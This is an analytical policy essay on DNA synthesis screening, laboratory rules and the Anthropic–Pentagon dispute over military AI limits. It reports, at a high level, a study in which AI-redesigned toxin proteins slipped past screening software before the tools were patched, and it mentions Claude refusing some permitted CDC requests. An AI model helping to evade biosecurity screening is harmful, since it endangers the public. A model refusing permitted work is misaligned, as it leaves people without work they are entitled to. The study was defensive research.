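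One condition on the list was a model that "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can reproduce. If such a model appeared, officials were to assess the risk of someone using it to make a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 *Science* published a study in which scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and may help doctors treat infections.

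It is debatable whether this meets the condition. Only about one in 20 of the roughly 300 designs the team tested worked, so the results were hardly predictable. Viruses that infect bacteria are also much simpler than most that infect people. But meeting the condition only triggers an assessment, and the result seems close enough to justify one. The National Academies' caution about restrictions still looks reasonable, although their description of the tools' limits was soon out of date.

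The plan's larger weakness is that nobody has to tell the government about a new design tool. Crook's proposal would partly fix this. Developers would fill in a checklist on a model's size, training data, intended use and known potential for misuse, and a committee at their institution would review it during research, development and release. The National Institutes of Health would lead the effort, and the checklists would eventually become public. This is a light burden, but universities gain prestige from publishing new tools, so their committees may be reluctant to object.

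### How a DNA supplier checks an order

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online. Synthesis screening lets the supplier stop a dangerous order before making it, and usually goes like this:

1. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
2. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds no concerning match, the supplier makes the DNA. If it does, a specialist checks whether the match is meaningful, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
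4. If the concern remains, the supplier asks about the customer's institution, the purpose of the work and any permits it requires.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and reports unresolved concerns to the authorities.

Checking the customer matters as much as checking the sequence, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer. DNA companies responded by developing common checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

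Screening DNA orders remained voluntary. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement largely an honour system. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the business. Gammack has a commercial interest in making his competitors screen, but it seems to coincide with the public's interest here.

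### When AI redesigns a protein

Most screening software flags an ordered DNA sequence if it is similar enough to a known toxin gene. AI design tools create a problem because they can write a very different sequence for a protein that may do the same job as the toxin.

Researchers led by a team at Microsoft tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the designs through several screening tools. The tools missed many of the redesigned versions, and some missed far more than others. Before publishing, the researchers told the companies that make the tools, which then updated their software. The updated tools flagged, on average, about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

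Nobody made the proteins, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have worked and probably overstates the practical danger. A toxin is also much less dangerous than a virus that spreads. But the 3 percent that still went undetected are worrying, because a person with a design tool can produce many versions.

The quick repair, which resembles the early-warning system for AI developers described earlier, worked because a few companies could install it. This work needs continued funding, since each improvement in design tools may require another update. Shrestha Rath, another contributor to FAS's collection, had recommended that developers of biological AI tools work with developers of screening software.

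Screening for function would address the problem more directly, by checking what a protein does instead of what it looks like. It is also much harder, because scientists often cannot predict from a sequence alone whether a protein is harmful. The software will flag more harmless proteins and miss more harmful ones.

### How long the American rule took

US policy on screening DNA orders began long after the ability it was meant to control. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe what followed as "a progression of reactive steps". But there is no publicly known case of an attacker using mail-order DNA to make a pathogen, so screening rules can still come before the harm.

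In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. The framework presented this requirement as a way to manage the risks of AI and still benefit from its use in biology.

According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the framework was to start in two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, against lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. From 13 October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 nucleotides, look for harmful sequences from organisms not on the lists, and try to detect orders that customers had split into harmless-looking pieces. In the first stage,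 suppliers could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and it became unclear whether the old rules still applied in the meantime. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article, treats them as in force until the replacement arrived, but ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration had scrapped them.

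On 2 October 2026, a lawyer warned companies that the second stage would begin in 11 days. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the government had promised guidance on how to recognise dangerous functions but still had not issued it. Without that guidance, a company that wanted to comply could not know what software to buy.

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the president's order and a year after the old framework's second stage was due. Those 29 months are close to the two to three years that federal agencies typically need for a rule, even though Congress didn't have to pass anything and officials already had a framework to work from. The delay is good evidence for starting early, but it also shows that an early start gives little protection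 if the next government halts the work and starts over.

### What the new policy requires

The replacement is stronger than the framework in several ways. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Washington security nonprofit NTI, explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers and keep records for at least eight years.

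NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying new ones. It will also test suppliers and their software by trying to get past them, whereas the old system relied mostly on companies' statements that they complied. The software will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This may help investigators notice a pattern that no single company could see.

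The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine may make only what verified software has approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. But machines already in laboratories can still be used as before. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raises this concern in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it, according to the same account.

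A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Grantees could also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. These penalties should make universities take the policy seriously, but may also lead some administrators to forbid useful work that looks risky.

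### Whom the policy misses

The president's May 2025 order was meant to extend the screening rules to research without federal funding. The final policy says only that officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders. NTI points out that nothing enforces this. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders.

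By one estimate, federally funded institutions make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Most large suppliers will therefore want certification, and many will find it easier to screen everyone than to run two systems. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will do so. But the customers who most worry biosecurity specialists, such as a skilled individual working alone, are in the remaining quarter, where no funding agency oversees them.

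Screening by most suppliers also gives less protection than it seems. Suppose four-fifths of suppliers screen their orders and catch 90 percent of dangerous ones. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening altogether. Getting the last few suppliers to screen therefore matters far more than their share of sales suggests.

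Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, accept this and want governments and companies to avoid disclosing which suppliers might let a bad order through. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security, and Alexanian earlier proposed rules for automated laboratories. By 2030, they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for ordinary scientists to buy. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with a public list of certified suppliers, which would draw attention to the companies missing from it.

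The 50-nucleotide limit is another gap. Esvelt warns that somebody could try to evade it by splitting an order among several companies. Monrad and colleagues say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of technical advances over the previous six months, and that more capable AI agents may require changes to current screening. They are funding methods for checking shorter sequences. Their organisation has campaigned for screening, but they say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

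The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which seems too slow if the technology can change the field's plans in six months. NIST can update its standards and list of dangerous sequences sooner, but its duties depend on funding that the policy does not provide. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer quoted by Wang, says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

### What a law would add

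In a June 2026 letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a large group of scientists, security experts and business leaders asked Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and executives of DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter.

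The signatories want the duty to cover machines as well as orders, and want suppliers to keep records. Records can help investigators connect purchases that looked harmless separately, and knowing that an order is traceable may deter a buyer from misusing it. The signatories also prefer one national standard to conflicting state laws. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would create similar duties within that state.

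Supporting this places very little burden on the AI companies, because the duty would fall mainly on the companies that make DNA. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy likewise places its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models. Suppliers are well placed to stop a dangerous order, so the letter isn't wrong to focus on them. But screening DNA cannot replace testing the models, because a model might also help an attacker who already has a sample.

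Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the main Senate bill, S. 3741, in January 2026, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports it. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NIST would run a test site where companies and officials could try out screening tools and rules. The executive branch would also have to look for gaps in its biosecurity powers and start closing those it can. Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan have a narrower bill in the House, H.R. 10197.

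NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills. Its version would cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screening software, including against AI-designed sequences. This division is sensible because it puts the duty to screen in the statute but leaves out the technical list. Congress made the mistake of writing that kind of detail into law in 1998, when it put commercial satellites on the munitions list by statute.

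NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A future president could rewrite the November policy, as President Trump replaced the 2024 framework.

### Britain, Europe and China

Britain adopted a weaker rule that covers more people. In October 2024, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance applies to all suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in the country, including resellers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines, regardless of who funds the research. It aims to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate work.

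Epstein and colleagues show that the British checks closely resemble the American ones. Customers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. Suppliers should verify identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. For some organisms, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally possess the sequence. But these checks are guidance, so a supplier does not break the law by ignoring them.

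In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA of concern, or machines that can make it, to screen for dangerous sequences and check that buyers have a legitimate need. Member states would enforce the rules with penalties. The duties wouldn't depend on research funding. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree on the text before it becomes law.

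| Rule | Whom it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Condition of funding, with penalties |
| US law preferred by NTI | All suppliers, resellers and machine makers selling to US and foreign customers | Would be binding |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | All suppliers and users in the UK | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act proposal, December 2025 | Suppliers on the EU market, whatever their customers' funding | Would be binding |

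Western rules cannot cover the whole DNA market, because China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of talks between the United States and China. The case for cooperation is stronger here than for most AI rules, because an epidemic could harm both countries and neither would have to reveal a weapon or slow its AI companies. An international technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but countries do not have to adopt it, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* finds that many have no screening rules.

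### Dangerous experiments

Screening cannot catch every dangerous project, because scientists can also alter organisms they already have. Discussing the November policy, Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Rules on laboratory work are meant to catch the projects that screening misses.

In the United States, these rules come from law, guidance and professional custom. The Congressional Research Service says no single federal law covers laboratory safety and security. Enforceable penalties exist mainly under the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins.

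In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research, under the same presidential order that led to the DNA policy. It aims to stop "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that could make a pathogen or toxin substantially more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The policy replaces rules that relied partly on a list of pathogens. Researchers, their institutions and funding agencies must now consider a project's possible consequences before the government pays for it, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

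A test based on consequences can cover an organism that nobody has made yet, including one designed by AI. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban, which depends on purpose, has the same advantage. But a list is easier to apply, because two careful committees could disagree about what an experiment might produce, and may not find out until after the experiment.

The policy applies when scientists plan to create or modify a dangerous agent based on an idea from a computer model. It generally doesn't prohibit work limited to building the model or producing designs with it, unless that work involves an entity of concern.

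There are good reasons to draw the line at making a pathogen rather than modelling one. Many designs would fail in a living cell, and modelling also helps scientists anticipate new variants and prepare vaccines. Officials would struggle to police modelling because it needs no special facility, whereas making a pathogen requires equipment, materials and usually a biosafety committee's approval.

The policy has a gap because the person who creates a design may not be the one who makes it. A grantee could publish a powerful model without carrying out any prohibited experiment, and someone with private money could then use it in a laboratory the policy does not cover, leaving the supplier's check as perhaps the only safeguard. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

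Automated laboratories could make it easier to turn designs into experiments. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, and the system tested more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients over six rounds. According to Hindustan Times, this cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40 percent, from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the task was harmless.

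To supervise such work, Alexanian's proposal in FAS's collection would have laboratories sequence the organisms they receive from customers to check that the labels are right. When machines modify an organism without supervision, the laboratory would check it after a set number of rounds for any dangerous trait it had acquired. She thought officials should begin with voluntary guidance, let laboratories test it, and later make it a condition of funding, as they did with DNA orders. The DNA example suggests that officials should allow many years for these steps. Sentinel Bio is only now starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies.

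### Cost and lost science

Stricter screening takes more of specialists' time. Suppose a supplier gets 10,000 orders a month and its software flags 1 percent of them. If a specialist spends two hours on each flagged order, the supplier needs 200 hours a month, or slightly more than one full-time employee. If checking shorter stretches of DNA raises the share to 3 percent, the supplier needs nearly four employees. A large company can spread their salaries over many customers more easily than a small one can.

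Esvelt supports the DNA policy but expects it to burden university biosafety officers heavily. Those officers must also help apply the July research policy, and the paperwork will leave them less time to inspect laboratories and train people.

Restrictions can also prevent useful discoveries. The blogger who described the National Academies' report argues that limiting design tools because of speculative misuse could slow the vaccines and treatments needed in the next pandemic, and he cites COVID-19 as proof of how much speed matters. The danger is greatest when research policy is vague. A team that wants to know whether a virus could become resistant to a drug may have to grow resistant viruses. An administrator who fears losing the institution's grants may refuse permission, even if the work would probably pass review.

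Research lost to these controls is hard to count because nobody sees the experiments that scientists decided not to propose. Officials could track part of the loss and publish how many projects they reject, how long reviews take, and how many flagged DNA orders turn out to be legitimate. Those figures would also show whether reviewers were approving everything.

Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccine research, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These defences protect people against natural diseases as well as deliberate attacks. But they cost far more than screening and take years to build, and even a good vaccine arrives after some people have fallen ill.

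## Who decides: the executive, the company or the legislature

How long a rule lasts depends a great deal on who has the power to change it. President Trump could replace the 2024 rules on DNA orders because the previous administration had issued them without Congress. AI companies can likewise rewrite the biological thresholds they set for themselves. In military AI, a dispute over who can change the rules reached the courts in 2026, after Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its terms and the Defense Department blacklisted the company.

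### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for them were looser than its terms for the public and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

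In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

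Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when his AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that had been meant for suppliers tied to hostile foreign powers. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

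Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

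### What each side argued

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic wanted to constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, this is the department's best point, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

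Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. In his view, a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

Anthropic answered that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

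The objection about weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft will break up above a certain speed. The developer is well placed to give that warning, which may stop being true when the model improves. The objection about surveillance, by contrast, is mostly a judgement that the law is inadequate, and a software company has no special authority to make that judgement for the country.

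The department's fear of sabotage had little basis. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the model is on the department's systems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could do so, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Before delivering a model, a developer can still train it to refuse certain requests. This is more troublesome for an army than a contract term, because a refusal stops the work immediately, whereas lawyers can argue about a breach of contract afterwards. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then fixed the problem. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, which should catch most such refusals but perhaps not the rare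 ones.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael's description is much broader than the two limits on which the talks broke down, and it is closer to the terms Anthropic had offered to relax than to those it insisted on keeping.

### Two courts, two answers

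Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results on much the same facts.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
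| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

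The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act depends on what a supplier does, not why. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block work the department considers necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says his evidence included the refusals at another agency and a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had given the second point much less weight. By her account, an unnamed executive had questioned an operation, and Amodei had then told the department that the company had no objection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018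 act also requires malice.

The department may therefore keep Anthropic out of defence contracts, though other agencies may use its products. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises concerns about how far the court's reasoning extends. If the ability to change a product is enough to make its maker a risk, the firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would also be one. Almost every software supplier can change its product, so the decision gives the department strong leverage over any company that wants to attach conditions.

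On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

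### The argument for Congress

A week before Hegseth's deadline expired, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that neither side should settle the question. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. He thinks that a company may refuse to sell on terms it dislikes and that the government may then buy elsewhere. But he also says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

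He argues for legislation because a contract limit fails when the government changes supplier, and executive policy fails when a new president or defense secretary takes office. In his view, only a statute survives both changes, and only Congress can give the rules proper democratic authority.

The events of 27 February support the claim about contracts, because the department had a replacement supplier the same day. Replacing the software took longer. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The department's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the break, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

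Violations of contract limits are also hard to detect, even if the government keeps the same supplier. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or a whistleblower.

The limits would be harder to avoid if every leading developer insisted on them. The idea has some support inside rival companies, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But if every leading developer did insist, a handful of executives would be setting military policy for the whole country. Rozenshtein asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a later president whose AI supplier refuses to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law.

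A contract limit can be useful even if it fails. The dispute drew public attention to two questions that few people outside the field had been discussing, and by June a Senate committee had written limits addressing both into its defence bill.

The claim about democratic authority needs more defence than Rozenshtein gives it, because voters elect the president too. Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide, not technology executives. Congress has a better claim to this job for two reasons. It has to debate and publish most of its rules, with the opposition taking part. Its members also don't command the weapons or run the surveillance, so they are not writing limits for themselves.

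Statutes tend to last. In 2005 Congress restricted military interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual, and in 2015 it extended the restriction to the rest of the government. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but he would have needed Congress to change the law, and it never did. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has been less effective. It requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration bombed Libya for longer than that, arguing that the campaign did not count as "hostilities".

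Presidents can also stretch statutes to cover things that Congress probably never considered. For example, Rozenshtein doubted in February that either of the two supply chain laws would allow the designation, since both seemed aimed at foreign saboteurs, but the appeals court has upheld the application of one to an American company over its terms of use. For a law on military AI to remain effective, Congress has to define the key words tightly enough that officials cannot redefine them later.

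### What survived a change of president

Executive policy has been more mixed than Rozenshtein's argument suggests. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, along with a framework of prohibited uses. The framework forbade agencies, among other things, to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies could not remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained people.

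President Trump revoked Biden's broader 2023 order on AI as soon as he took office, but he apparently left the national security memorandum in place at first. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then imposed the "any lawful use" clause in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The clause stops suppliers from adding their own limits. It does not by itself repeal the government's internal bans, but it leaves nobody outside the government with a contractual right to object if officials ignore or withdraw them.

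In June 2026 President Trump issued his own directive on the subject, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, and ordered the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The weapons policy had survived three changes of president since 2012, probably because it gave the armed forces a way to get approval for weapons they wanted. Executive policy can evidently outlast an administration when the people it governs find it useful.

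Some of the 2024 framework's bans covered conduct that was already illegal. The Constitution, for example, forbids punishing people for their political speech. The bans that went beyond existing law, such as the rules on biometric data and casualty estimates, were most at risk because only a president's policy supported them.

The parts that Congress had written into law were harder for a new president to undo. The 2024 framework's nuclear principle has a counterpart in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, so a memorandum cannot erase it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department must also tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and explain why. It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reporting duties would inform Congress if the president weakened the directive,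 but Congress could stop him only by passing a new law.

### The case for leaving it to the executive

The executive can act much faster than Congress. If an enemy finds a way to fool a targeting system, the Defense Department can restrict the system the next day. The department also employs the people who test and operate weapons, and it has the intelligence behind a decision. A published law could also show an enemy what to exploit, such as a rule that drones must abort when jammed.

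Supporters of executive control also rely on the president's role as commander-in-chief, which judges are reluctant to interfere with. In April 2026 the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the department's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. Judges who feel unable to assess the technology or the military need will tend to defer to the department on both.

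The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for "the land and naval Forces". A general rule, such as a ban on a type of weapon, fits that power well, but choosing targets or directing a battle would not. The arguments from speed and expertise support the same division. The executive needs freedom to run operations and adjust software, but it does not need to decide overnight whether the army may carry out mass surveillance of citizens.

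### The case against relying on Congress

Congress may fail to act, since it often passes even its ordinary spending bills late. It also has little technical advice of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and although the Government Accountability Office has since built a science team, many members still learn about AI mainly from companies and departments with an interest in the outcome.

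The president's veto is a more basic obstacle, because a bill that limits the sitting president needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell well short of overriding him. Congress therefore has its best chance to limit a military use of AI before the president and the armed forces come to value that use. This reason for setting rules early doesn't depend on forecasting the technology.

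Waiting for a crisis to set limits might backfire. Legislators can move quickly after a disaster, but mostly to give the executive more power. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks.

Company limits and executive policy are not good substitutes for legislation. A company can refuse to sell a product but cannot forbid the government to build one, and an executive policy binds officials only while their superiors want it to. Congress seems better suited to writing a few firm prohibitions and a procedure for everything else than to judging individual systems.

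### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, has proposed such a procedure. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* she argues that AI in national security is hidden twice. The inner box is the model, whose reasoning even its developers struggle to explain. The outer box is government secrecy, which keeps the public and most of Congress from knowing that the system exists. There is no equivalent here of the people who can normally challenge a bad algorithm, such as rejected loan applicants.

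Deeks suggests rules for the riskiest national security uses of AI similar to the law on covert action, which covers operations where the United States tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. That law is a framework statute, which sets who may authorise an activity, by what procedure and with what reporting, without deciding each case. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation is necessary and important to national security, and the intelligence committees must normally be told before it begins.

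Suppose the National Security Agency wants an AI agent that can break into foreign servers attacking the American power grid and shut them down, without a person approving each step. Under a law closely modelled on the covert action statute, approval might go like this:

1. The agency's lawyers decide whether the system belongs to the high-risk class that the statute defines. It probably does, since it acts without approval and could damage another country's infrastructure.
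2. The agency tests the system and describes which networks it may enter, what it may do there, how often it picks the wrong server, and how staff can stop it.
3. The president signs a finding that names the purpose and the agencies involved. The finding cannot authorise anything illegal or approve an operation after the event. In an emergency the president may decide orally but must put the decision in writing within 48 hours.
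4. The committees receive the finding before the agent starts work. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders.
5. Members cannot veto the plan, but they can object in private, demand changes, and later try to cut off the money.
6. If the agency replaces the underlying model, or wants to let the agent attack servers in allied countries, it reports a significant change to the committees.

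Much of the benefit would come before anyone in Congress read the file, because an agency that has to explain its error rate to the president may decide not to propose a poorly tested system. The procedure would also create a dated record of who made the decision, which investigators would need if the agent shut down a hospital.

Notifying Congress works only if presidents comply. In 1986 President Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and kept it from Congress for about ten months. The rules on written findings date from 1991 and were largely a response to that scandal. Members who receive a finding cannot discuss it publicly, and they may have no staff who can judge a test of an AI agent.

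The number of approvals is another problem. Covert operations are presumably rare enough for a president to consider each one, but AI is spreading through ordinary military work. If 200 uses a year qualified as high-risk, the president would have to approve about four a week, and the signature would soon become a formality. The high-risk category would have to be narrow, perhaps with cabinet officers approving less serious uses. The procedure also does more to open the outer box than the inner one, since a president can sign a finding without understanding how the model chooses a server. Requiring the agency to send the committees its full test results, including the failures, would partly make up for this.

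### When surveillance is already legal

"Any lawful use" permits the most in domestic surveillance, because American privacy law developed when watching people was expensive. A 1986 statute generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop data brokers, which hardly existed in their modern form when Congress passed it, from selling the government similar information. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it was buying commercial location data that included Americans' phones, and that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchases.

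Until recently, cost limited what an agency could do with such data. Say an analyst needs four hours to combine one person's movements, purchases and social media posts into a profile. Profiling a million people would take 4 million hours, or about 2,000 analysts working for a year. If a language model could do it for 10 cents a person, the bill would be $100,000. Each step might be as lawful as before, but no legislature has decided that the government should be able to profile a million people.

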